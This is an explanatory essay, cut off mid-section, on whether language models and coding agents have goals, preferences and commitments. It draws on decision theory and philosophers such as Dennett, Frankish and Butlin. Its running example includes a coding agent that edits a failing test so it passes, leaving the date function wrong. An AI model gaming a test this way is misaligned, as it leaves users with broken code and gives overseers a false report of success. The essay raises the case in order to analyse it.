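# What it would take for a language model to count as an agent: goals, preferences and commitment under uncertainty

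## What is a language model, and what are we asking when we ask whether it is an agent?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies now leave these models running for hours on tasks such as repairing software, with access to files and commands. People who watch them work say that the model wants to finish the job, prefers one repair to another, or is sticking to its plan. Whether these descriptions are literally true depends partly on what the model does and partly on what it takes for anything to want, prefer or stick to something.

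### From a text to the next word

The text that a model receives at one time is its context. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the context "So long and thanks for" with the vocabulary shrunk to four words. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

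probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all words

The results are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

A separate step then picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token, here "all". The same context therefore always produces the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. A real vocabulary also contains many odd tokens. Each is very improbable, but plain sampling picks one of them often enough to produce weird sentences.

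The usual remedy is a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95. At 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25, and the choice is nearly random. Whoever runs the system can change the temperature without changing the network, so how firmly a model seems to favour one answer depends partly on the setting they choose.

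The program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the whole computation again. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 as the next word. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, just as the user's text is.

### From predictor to language agent

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives stretches of real text, much of it from the web, and computes probabilities for each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", to which the network gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is about 0.82. If it continues with "that", at 0.08, the loss is about 2.53 and the correction is larger. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a base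 model. It continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Developers make the base model usable through post-training. They train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then show it pairs of responses to the same request, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, used for mathematics and programming, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the solution is correct or whether the code compiles, and returns a reward of, say, +1 or −1. This method rewards results instead of resemblance to existing text, which may or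 may not be enough to give a model goals.

A chatbot needs little more than a model that continues text. The developer puts a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and the model continues the combined text with a reply.

Engineers turn a language model into a language agent by adding what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and connects its outputs to tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command on the user's machine. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends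 the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message, which may report that the work is finished or ask the user something.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each time, Codex resends the entire history, so the new prompt begins with the old one unchanged. When the history is about to exceed the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call), the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The model's weights do not change during the task, so only the context and the agent's changes to the machine carry over from one step to the next.

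Suppose a program contains a function that counts the days between two dates. Someone has written a test for it, a short piece of code that runs the function from 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025 and passes only if the answer is 366, since 2024 was a leap year. The function returns 365, so the test fails. A user tells a coding agent to make the test pass. The agent reads both files and runs the test. It can then do one of three things. It can correct the function's leap-year rule. It can edit the test to expect 365, which makes the test pass but leaves the function wrong. Or it can ask the user what the function is supposed to count.

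### What "agent" runs together

People define "agent" differently depending on their purposes. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) propose a profile of agency rather than a canonical definition, with separate scales for capacities such as representing the environment, pursuing goals, choosing by expected value, planning, learning from feedback and working without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both score low but above zero on this profile. For the coding agent, we only need to distinguish four claims that the word "agent" tends to combine: that it acts on the world, has a goal, has preferences, and is committed to a plan.

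There is little doubt that a coding agent acts on the world. When its harness runs a command that rewrites the date function, a file on someone's computer changes. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. A coding agent that reruns the test after each edit fits this definition, but so does a robot vacuum cleaner. A program that deletes old files every night at two also changes the world, and it uses no feedback.

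A goal is a state of affairs that a system organises its behaviour to bring about, across changes in circumstances. If the agent corrects the leap-year rule, that one run fits the goal of making the test pass, of having a function that counts days correctly, or of doing what the user would approve of. Telling these goals apart requires changing the circumstances. If the agent is then told that the test itself contains a typing error, a system organised around correct code will leave the function alone, while one organised around a passing test may change the function to match the error. It matters less who supplied the goal, because a goal that comes from outside can still organise everything the system does. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the humans who operate such systems mostly set their end goals, as a passenger sets the destination of a driverless taxi, and leave them to work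 out the sub-goals and the route.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another that shows in choice. A goal alone need not supply one. If the goal is to make a test pass, for example, fixing the bug and editing the test both achieve it. An agent that prefers fixing the bug has to choose that when both options are available, and choose it again when the request is worded differently or the files are listed in another order. A single choice is weak evidence of a preference, especially for a system that samples its words, because the same prompt might by chance lead to a fix in one run and an edited test in the next.

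Commitment is the way an intention, plan or promise constrains later choices, including the conditions under which it may be given up. Suppose the agent starts by writing down a plan to correct the leap-year rule and leave the tests alone. Codex has a built-in tool for recording such plans, so the plan stays in the context. Forty steps later, the correction has broken two other functions, and editing the test now looks easier. A system that compares its options afresh at every step will follow the plan only while the plan ranks best. Until another option ranks higher, an observer couldn't distinguish this system from one that is bound by its plan. A system that kept to its plan whatever happened would be defective, though. If the user writes that 365 was the intended answer all along, it should drop the plan. Philosophers have also asked whether a human commitment is anything more than a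 strong preference.

### Preference, credence and expected utility

Decision theory makes these notions more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as of choice, concerned mainly with how such attitudes should fit together. Decision theory represents preferences by utilities, which are numbers that are higher for more preferred outcomes. It represents beliefs by credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The orthodox rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

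Suppose that a correctly repaired function is worth 10 to the coding agent, a botched repair is worth 0, and stopping to ask is worth a sure 6, because the user will sort the matter out but loses time. Suppose also that the agent's credence that its repair will work is 70%. Then:

expected utility of attempting the fix = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

expected utility of asking = 6

The agent should attempt the fix. At a credence of 60% the two options tie, and at 50% the agent should ask, because the fix is worth only 5. The absolute size of the numbers doesn't matter. Doubling every utility and adding 3 gives 17 for the fix and 15 for asking, which leaves the choice unchanged. The relative spacing of the utilities does matter, because it determines how much risk of a botched repair the agent should accept to avoid the interruption.

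Whether an agent edits the test depends on its utilities. If it values a working function, editing the test is worth 0 or less and ranks last, but if it values only a passing test, editing is worth a nearly certain 10 and ranks first. Two systems with the same beliefs about the code can therefore make opposite choices solely because they value different outcomes. Inferring an agent's beliefs and values from its choice is harder than predicting the choice from them. An agent that stops to ask may have a credence below 60% that its repair works, or it may be quite confident and rate asking above 7. One choice isn't enough to determine both the belief and the value, so an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

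A language model's token probabilities are about which piece of text comes next, so we can't simply read them as its credences about the world. If the context ends with "I have corrected the rule and the test now", the model may give "passes" a probability of 0.95 because sentences that begin this way usually end with that word. That is different from being 95% confident that the test passes. It might be possible to derive the model's credences from its token probabilities, but someone would have to show how.

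### Agency without consciousness, and beyond the label

None of these definitions mentions experience. Something could rank its options and hold to its plans without feeling anything. Millière and Buckner likewise say that even if systems built on language models have some limited form of agency, it does not follow that they are conscious. The distinction matters because many people do not make it. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, whereas they see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. Someone could still argue that only a conscious being can truly desire anything, which would link the two questions again, but that would require an argument beyond these definitions.

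Whether "agent" is a useful word is a separate question. Engineers call any language model with a harness around it an agent, so in their sense it is one by definition. A programmer may also find it useful to think of Codex as wanting the test to pass. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal is anything more than being described this way, if the description is useful enough. But changing the vocabulary does not change what the coding agent will do when it can edit the test file but not the date function.

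The equally quick argument for answering no, that a language model only predicts the next token and so cannot have goals or anything similar, commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It overlooks post-training, which optimises models for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. The coding agent does produce its output one token at a time, but those tokens may or may not be organised, over two hundred steps, around getting the date function right. Exposing the fallacy does not show that they are, so finding out requires a test that a system could fail.

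## What must be true of a system for it to have goals?

Philosophers disagree about what determines whether a language model has goals. Some consider only what the system does. Others consider what goes on inside it, whether it has anything to lose, or whether its outputs belong to it in the way a promise belongs to the person who made it. The same coding agent, repairing a date function, can pass one of these tests and fail another.

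### Goals that explain behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the best-known versions. Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts anything alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An agent that wants the date test to pass will therefore correct the function if it believes the leap-year rule is wrong, and correct the test if it believes the test contains a typo.

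In Dennett's version, a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains the three stances from which Dennett thought we can predict a system. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker, or evolution, built it to do. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and predict that it will act rationally on that basis. If an animal is dehydrated and can see a pool, we predict that it will walk to the pool, unless it believes that a predator is waiting there. Against a chess program, the intentional stance is the only practical one, so a human opponent has to consider whether it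 wants to capture the bishop.

Frankish calls such theories shallow because they don't specify a system's internal workings. In deep theories, beliefs and desires are internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour. He lists Lewis among the deep theorists because Lewis took beliefs to be internal states with a particular causal role.

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that a good explanation of behaviour must be accurate, make predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and make those predictions easy to derive. "The apple wants to fall" fails because we have no independent way of telling when an apple wants to fall. "She wants coffee" does better because it predicts that she will buy a cup, that she will want less after several, and that she may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would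 be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when a friend will want coffee.

They argue that language models resemble the coffee drinker more than the apple. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. The model's weights explain this answer, but nobody can work it out from them. We can easily predict it from the hypothesis that the model believes what it read about Lu. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. The hypothesis would be useless if the model's answers about Lu were radically inconsistent. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that the model believed anything, though how much inconsistency they can tolerate is a hard question.

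### Names for new things

The case so far is for beliefs, but Lederman and Mahowald also argue for intentions, starting from a rival account of what models do. Some researchers compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no goals of their own. If the comparison holds, a model's words have meaning only because they derive from words that a person meant, like the words on a photocopy. This account can explain most of what models write, including new sentences, since a model can copy individual words from its training text along with the patterns that make sentences intelligible.

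Invented names are harder to explain on the view that a language model's words get their meaning only from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no text in the training data used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a stronger case, because the thing named is new too. In that case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names.

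On a standard theory defended by Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If the model has no intentions, some human must supply them, and Lederman and Mahowald object to each candidate. Human feedback in training seems inessential, because they expect models trained without it to do the task well enough. The developers may have built the model only to measure the probability of sentences. A random process could generate the prompt, in which case there would be no user's intentions to rely on. Letting readers supply the meaning would make meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

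The argument supports attributing intentions that are much more limited than lasting goals. An intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" may last for a paragraph and affect only the use of that name. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simplest way to resist the argument, which is to deny that the invented names mean anything, and they claim only that the cases provide some evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions.

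### What a model represents and what it does

Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire relies on some combination of the two. They think language models clearly have the representations and may or may not have the dispositions.

They collect five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and owe their role to a process of selection such as evolution or training. Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Li's team then trained separate programs, called probes, to classify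 each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, and the probes had an error rate of 1.7%. Memorisation does not easily explain why a model trained only on games that began with three of Othello's four possible opening moves played equally well after the fourth.

The Othello model represents the board, but its behavior shows only that it can produce legal moves, not that it wants to win. Goldstein and Levinstein first look for dispositions to act in experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 proposed a more generous split if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's proposals stayed the same, but it asked for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take these adjustments as a sign that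 models can reason about other players. But the adjustments might also come from having the earlier round in the context, which would affect the amounts a text predictor produces whether or not it has a plan.

Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still see reasons for caution. The user supplies the goal, each session starts from a blank slate, and behaviour reflects a mixture of pretraining, later training, system prompt and instructions that may not form a coherent set of desires. The first two reasons are weak. Who chose the goal matters little, as with the driverless taxi's destination, and an agent that works towards one result for two hundred steps has a goal during those steps, regardless of what it forgets afterwards. The third reason is more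 serious, because competing tendencies might mean that the behaviour isn't directed at any single result.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have goals. If a slight rewording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to describe the model as pursuing one end by various means. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today would have no goals concerning the poem written yesterday. This is close to David Chalmers's proposal that we talk to conversation threads. Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs, in which case contradictory answers would be evidence that the model lies rather than that it lacks beliefs.

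The hypothesis that the model aims to please the user has the same problem as the apple example. Almost any output might please somebody, so the hypothesis predicts very little unless we can say in advance what would please this user. Treating the model as many short-lived agents is more promising, but it helps only if each agent behaves consistently within its own session. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for experiments that vary the prompt and measure whether plans persist.

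They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, who, like Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think a belief is an internal representation with the right causal role. Researchers can inspect everything inside a language model, which they can't do with a person. In the date example, researchers could look for an internal state that represents the correct number of days, alter it, and see whether the agent then edits a different file.

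### One goal or many

Frankish gives models the benefit of the doubt by adopting Dennett's test, with the odd result that ChatGPT 3.5 counts as having millions of beliefs. He asked it questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv (in another trial it said Paris), that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that Sally, who wanted to see the town where her favourite author married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

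Beliefs alone do not lead to action, so Frankish then looks for desires that could explain a model's answers. People speak because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone. Frankish sees no grounds for ascribing such desires to a language model, because it has no needs that communication could satisfy. When we take the intentional stance, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. But without some desire, the model has no reason to say anything, and the intentional interpretation fails.

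Frankish ascribes a single desire to language models, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must return text that is cooperative by human standards, meaning suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares this to a chess program, whose moves make sense if we ascribe to it a desire to play chess, without also ascribing a love of competition. He considers ascribing a desire to predict the next word instead, but then we would need to ascribe detailed beliefs about word sequences in every context, and predicting the model's behaviour would be no easier than from the design stance. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with many beliefs but only one goal.

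Frankish argues that people do more than play the chat game, because their speech is part of a much larger web of non-verbal behaviour that makes sense only if they have many other desires. That reason now applies, in part, to coding agents. Suppose that the agent has edited the leap-year rule. If its only goal is to produce suitable text, a fluent report that the test passes is enough. If its goal is to make the test pass, it will run the test before reporting, and try again if the test fails. The two hypotheses predict different changes to the files, so the chat game is no longer obviously the simpler interpretation.

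Frankish could treat commands as more moves in a larger game. He already allows a model to have subsidiary desires that serve its desire to play. But then a desire to repair the function would be one of them, and the agent would have a goal concerning the function, even if only as a means to playing.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire. This leaves open whether the quasi-desire is also a genuine desire, so experimenters can study a chatbot's quasi-desires while philosophers still disagree about desire itself. The drawback is that the definition is easy to meet, and a thermostat probably has some quasi-desires.

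### The thermostat

The usual objection to interpretationism is that it attributes goals to too many systems. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm enough, so the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. We can predict all of this by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but few people would say that it literally wants anything.

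One reply is that this isn't a good explanation, because a description of the switch predicts the same behaviour just as easily. Dennett advised against taking the intentional stance where another stance could feasibly predict just as well. Lederman and Mahowald likewise compare explanations before they ascribe anything, and they apply this to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, the hypothesis that it was looking up stock replies would predict both its mistakes and its successes. Anyone who ascribed beliefs to it would be wrong, so interpretationism does not make belief depend on what an observer happens to think.

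Dennett also gave a more generous reply, which grants the thermostat a goal but with less content. A thermostat cannot distinguish rooms or boilers from anything else, so we shouldn't say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. At most it acts when it believes that something is too something. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, the thermostat will heat a room that is already hot, which shows that its behaviour is organised around the sensor and not the room. Similarly, if the coding agent edits the test whenever that is easier than repairing the function, its behaviour is organised around the test result.

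On the stricter reply, a system has goals only as long as we lack an equally convenient explanation of its behavior, so better science might seem able to take its goals away. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this will happen to language models, because detailed accounts of the models' internals will be as unwieldy as neuroscience is for people, and neuroscience has not replaced talk of what people want. Dennett's more generous reply avoids the problem but requires accepting that goals are common and often trivial. Interpretationists can accept this because they never took having a goal to imply intelligence or consciousness, and many philosophers already ascribe beliefs and desires to spiders and fish. Someone relying on a coding agent needs to know what its goal is and how much disturbance the goal survives. The thermostat's goal is trivial and easily disrupted.

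### Something to lose

Nothing happens to a thermostat if the room stays cold. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models can't have goals because they are similarly unaffected by how things turn out. They work in the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity by which living things keep themselves going.

On one account, a system must meet three conditions to be an agent. It must produce or sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. What is good or bad for it must depend on what it needs to continue. And it must initiate its interactions with the environment and adjust them according to what is good or bad for it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its environment, sugar is good for it because its metabolism depends on sugar,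 and it moves itself to where there is more.

The norms don't have to be biological. Human habits also sustain one another, and together they make up an identity that a person acts to preserve. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher may struggle over a sentence for reasons that have nothing to do with survival. The system must also produce the movement itself. A hospital patient isn't acting when a nurse looks after him, even though he benefits.

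Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it. They argue that it fails the second because its standard of success is an external error measure that drives training, and nothing threatens it if it answers badly. As evidence, they point out that models can often identify their mistakes when asked, but never do so otherwise. They allow that models with tools partly satisfy the third condition. An ordinary model only responds to its prompt, whereas one that writes plans and stores notes also shapes the text that will determine its next step.

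The evidence about mistakes no longer holds for coding agents. An agent can rerun a test after an edit, see that it still fails and try another repair without anyone pointing out the error. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this is a failure only by the user's standard, and that the agent loses nothing by failing. That reply would shift their argument from what models cannot do to where their standards come from.

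Standards from outside a system can still govern what it does. An archivist may work hard to maintain a filing system that her predecessor invented. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that she has made its rules her own, because they fit into interests and plans that ultimately preserve her identity. This may well explain why people take on goals, but it doesn't show that a system could pursue a goal only in this way. Patrick Butlin, for instance, looks instead at whether a system learned to produce its outputs because of their value in bringing about later results.

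Two coding agents might treat the date function alike in every circumstance, yet differ in what keeps them running. One runs at a company's expense. The other must pay for its own computing from the fees it earns and shuts down for good if the money runs out, so only it has something to lose. An interpretationist would ascribe the same goal concerning the function to both. Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that the first has this goal, and perhaps that the second does, unless its work sustained it the way metabolism sustains a bacterium. They concede that language models easily qualify as agents on a computational view of the mind, which defines mental states by their role in processing information. But they object that this view counts any output as an action, and so loses the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown into one by the wind.

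### Outputs that belong to the system

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments that it can justify or repudiate. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own. It also needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its states are about something for the system itself and not only for those who interpret it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, and its display is about temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. On this view, drawing tokens at random makes a model's outputs vary but does not make them choices.

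Keshet replies to interpretationists that successful prediction shows how we model a system but leaves open whether its states mean anything to it. Keshet adds that functional organisation, however complex, is not enough to give them such meaning.

Even if all of this is correct, language models may still have goals. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, though nobody holds it morally responsible. The point about sampling is also limited, because removing the randomness by always taking the most likely token doesn't change Keshet's verdict. Keshet also accepts that free will doesn't require randomness, so the argument depends on the claim that a model only reproduces statistical patterns. But Keshet's description of training is incomplete. Keshet says that models never sample during training, which is true of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, however, the model samples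 its own attempts, and a program rewards those that work. This may still fall short of intrinsic intentionality, but Keshet would have to explain why.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models lack the intentions that give words their meaning. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intentions determine whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that the same is true of all words, because any sound or mark could follow countless conventions and the speaker's intentions determine which ones apply. These intentions can be implicit. Sita means the animal if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, leads her to say "bat".

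They argue that a model lacks even implicit intentions of this kind. It receives numbered tokens, and the number for "bat" is the same whichever meaning the word has. The network would process amino acids or browsing histories in the same way. Because training consists entirely of predicting tokens, the most a model could intend is to predict the next one.

Lederman and Mahowald count the impression that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone as some evidence that the model has intentions. Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that a new name needs an intention behind it, but they deny that the model has intentions and infer that the name refers to nobody, even though readers may learn true things from the text. To choose between these arguments, we need independent evidence of what happens inside the model.

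On that point, Hattangadi and Schoubye seem to be wrong about an important detail. The token for "bat" always starts with the same representation, but, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, every layer of the network then updates it based on the preceding words. The model's internal state at "bat" can therefore differ depending on whether the previous sentence was about cricket or caves, and that state influences what the model writes next. This is close to what Hattangadi and Schoubye require of Sita's concept. They also argue that any set of vectors can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. Someone could say the same about patterns of firing neurons, so this can't be a special problem for language models.

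*Deflating Deflationism*, by Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street (2025), examines two common ways of arguing that models have no mental states. One is to show that their impressive behaviour is fragile. The other is to explain how the behaviour arose in a way that makes mental states seem unnecessary, as Hattangadi and Schoubye do when they describe training. Grzankowski and colleagues think neither is decisive. A full account of token prediction doesn't settle whether a model has mental states, just as a full account of the neurons behind Sita's sentence wouldn't show that she meant nothing by it. They accept everyday ascriptions of undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, unless there is evidence against them, but recommend greater caution about consciousness. Keshet could fairly reply that owning a commitment is a demanding state, which is a good reason to treat it separately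 from having a goal.

### Agency by degrees

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency with a profile rather than a single threshold. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and its abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. Chai and Railton propose a similar profile. A chess program may plan many moves ahead but affect nothing beyond the board, while a thermostat heats a real room without planning. The same language model may run in a chatbot and in a coding agent, but the agent's tools give it more influence on the world and more room for planning. An engineer can therefore change a system's profile without changing the model's weights.

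Some of the old disagreements return when we try to fill in the profile. We can't say how far a chatbot acts for reasons until we know whether it has beliefs and desires to act on. Engineers call a coding agent autonomous if it works for hours without supervision, but Barandiaran and Almendros would call it automatic because it does not set its own norms. With Dung's approach, people can at least agree that the coding agent plans further ahead than the chatbot, even if they disagree about everything else.

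### Five systems compared

The table applies each test to five systems. The philosophers discuss only some of these cases, so several entries are extrapolations from their tests. The model trained only on text is a base model, which continues a ransom note as readily as a love letter.

| System | Does a goal explain its behaviour well? | Does it represent the world and act steadily? | Does it have something to lose? | Does it own its outputs? | Profile by degrees |
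|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: a goal about its sensor, or none | It carries information about temperature but does not reason | No | No | Slight goal-directedness, some direct effect, no planning |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Probably, within the game | No | No | Much planning, almost no effect outside the game |
| Model trained only on text | Beliefs perhaps, but its apparent goals change with the text | It has representations; steady action is doubtful | No | No | Little goal-directedness, no direct effect beyond text |
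| Chatbot | Yes: at least the goal of replying suitably | It has representations; steady action is an open question | No | No | Some goal-directedness, effects mostly through its users |
| Coding agent | Yes, during the task | Open, with stronger evidence of steady action | No, though it partly drives its own interactions | No | Direct effects, longer plans, goals set by the user |

Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about the chatbot and the coding agent concern facts. If the agent keeps working towards the same result when the user rewords the request, and if altering its internal representation of the code changes what it edits, they have much less reason to hesitate. Frankish's claim that models have only one goal is also factual, since a system that merely wanted to reply suitably would behave differently from one that wanted a working function. Researchers can also use probes to find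 out whether a model's internal states distinguish one kind of bat from the other.

The disagreement over whether a system must have something to lose in order to have goals is largely about the word "goal". Barandiaran and Almendros can agree with an interpretationist that the agent reruns its tests, that a user set the task and that the agent loses nothing by failing, and still deny that the agent has a goal. The disagreement would be factual if Barandiaran and Almendros predicted, say, that a system with nothing at stake will give up sooner when a task goes badly.

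Keshet's test is harder to classify because it depends on whether a state means something to the system itself. That seems to be a question of fact, but Keshet describes no observation that would show that a model had acquired such states.

If we define a "goal" as a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, we are using the word as interpretationists do. This definition does not settle whether the coding agent's goal is a correct function or only a passing test.

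## Can training on text prediction or on feedback produce goals?

Two coding agents may look alike even though one is organised around writing correct functions and the other around passing tests. If they do differ, the difference probably comes from their training. Butlin (2022) gives training a larger role in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, arguing that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs in a particular way, and that learning to predict text does not qualify.

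### Dretske's test

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, a system's output is an action if the system has an internal state that correlates with a feature of its environment, and it learns to produce the output in that state partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. The bird then pecks because it thinks, in Dretske's sense, that red pellets are in front of it. A thermostat doesn't act when it turns on the heating in the cold, because it didn't learn to do so; its manufacturer built in the connection.

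Butlin objects that image classifiers meet Dretske's conditions. AlexNet, a 2012 network, assigns pictures to 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compares its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights. Eventually one pattern of internal activity correlates with pandas, and training makes that pattern cause the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart has a function too and isn't one.

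### How credit reaches an early step

AlexNet used supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the model's output does not affect the next input. Pretraining a language model works in much the same way, with the actual next token as the correct output.

Reinforcement learning differs on both points. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. After each move, DQN received only the next screen, which depended partly on that move, and any change in the score. It was never told which move was correct. Some moves earn no points but are the only way to reach a part of the game where points are available.

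DQN deals with this by estimating the value of each action, called Q, which is the total reward it can expect to follow. After each move, it corrects its estimate in the direction of this error:

error = R + γ × Q(next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the reward just received. Q(next action) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

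Suppose a game has three moves and only the last earns a point. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the program applies each correction in full. On the first play, the estimate for the third move rises to 1. On the second play, the second move earns nothing but leads to a move worth 1, so its estimate rises to 0.9. On the third play, the estimate for the first move rises to 0.81. The program now favours an opening move that has never earned a point itself.

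Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and that promotes some form of feedback over whole episodes. He says that such learning is sensitive to instrumental value, the worth of an output as a means to a goal reached over several steps. We can then explain an output by what it contributes to later reward, and Butlin holds that this gives the system a goal.

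A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent on this view, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program that calculates a route from a map its programmer supplied isn't one either, because it hasn't learned anything. But a system remains an agent after its developers stop training it, since its past learning still explains what it does. So this view doesn't rule out language models whose weights stay fixed during a task.

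### One repair, three kinds of training

Suppose the coding agent has three turns to repair the date function. In the first, it either reads the test or rewrites the function from a guess. In the second, it edits the function, and in the third, it submits the result. At the start of training, it chooses each option for the first turn half the time.

Developers could train a language model to imitate transcripts of skilled programmers. Training treats each move in a transcript as the correct answer at that point, so if a programmer reads the test first, the model becomes more likely to do the same. The increase would be just as large if the programmer's repair had failed, because the loss does not depend on how the attempt ended.

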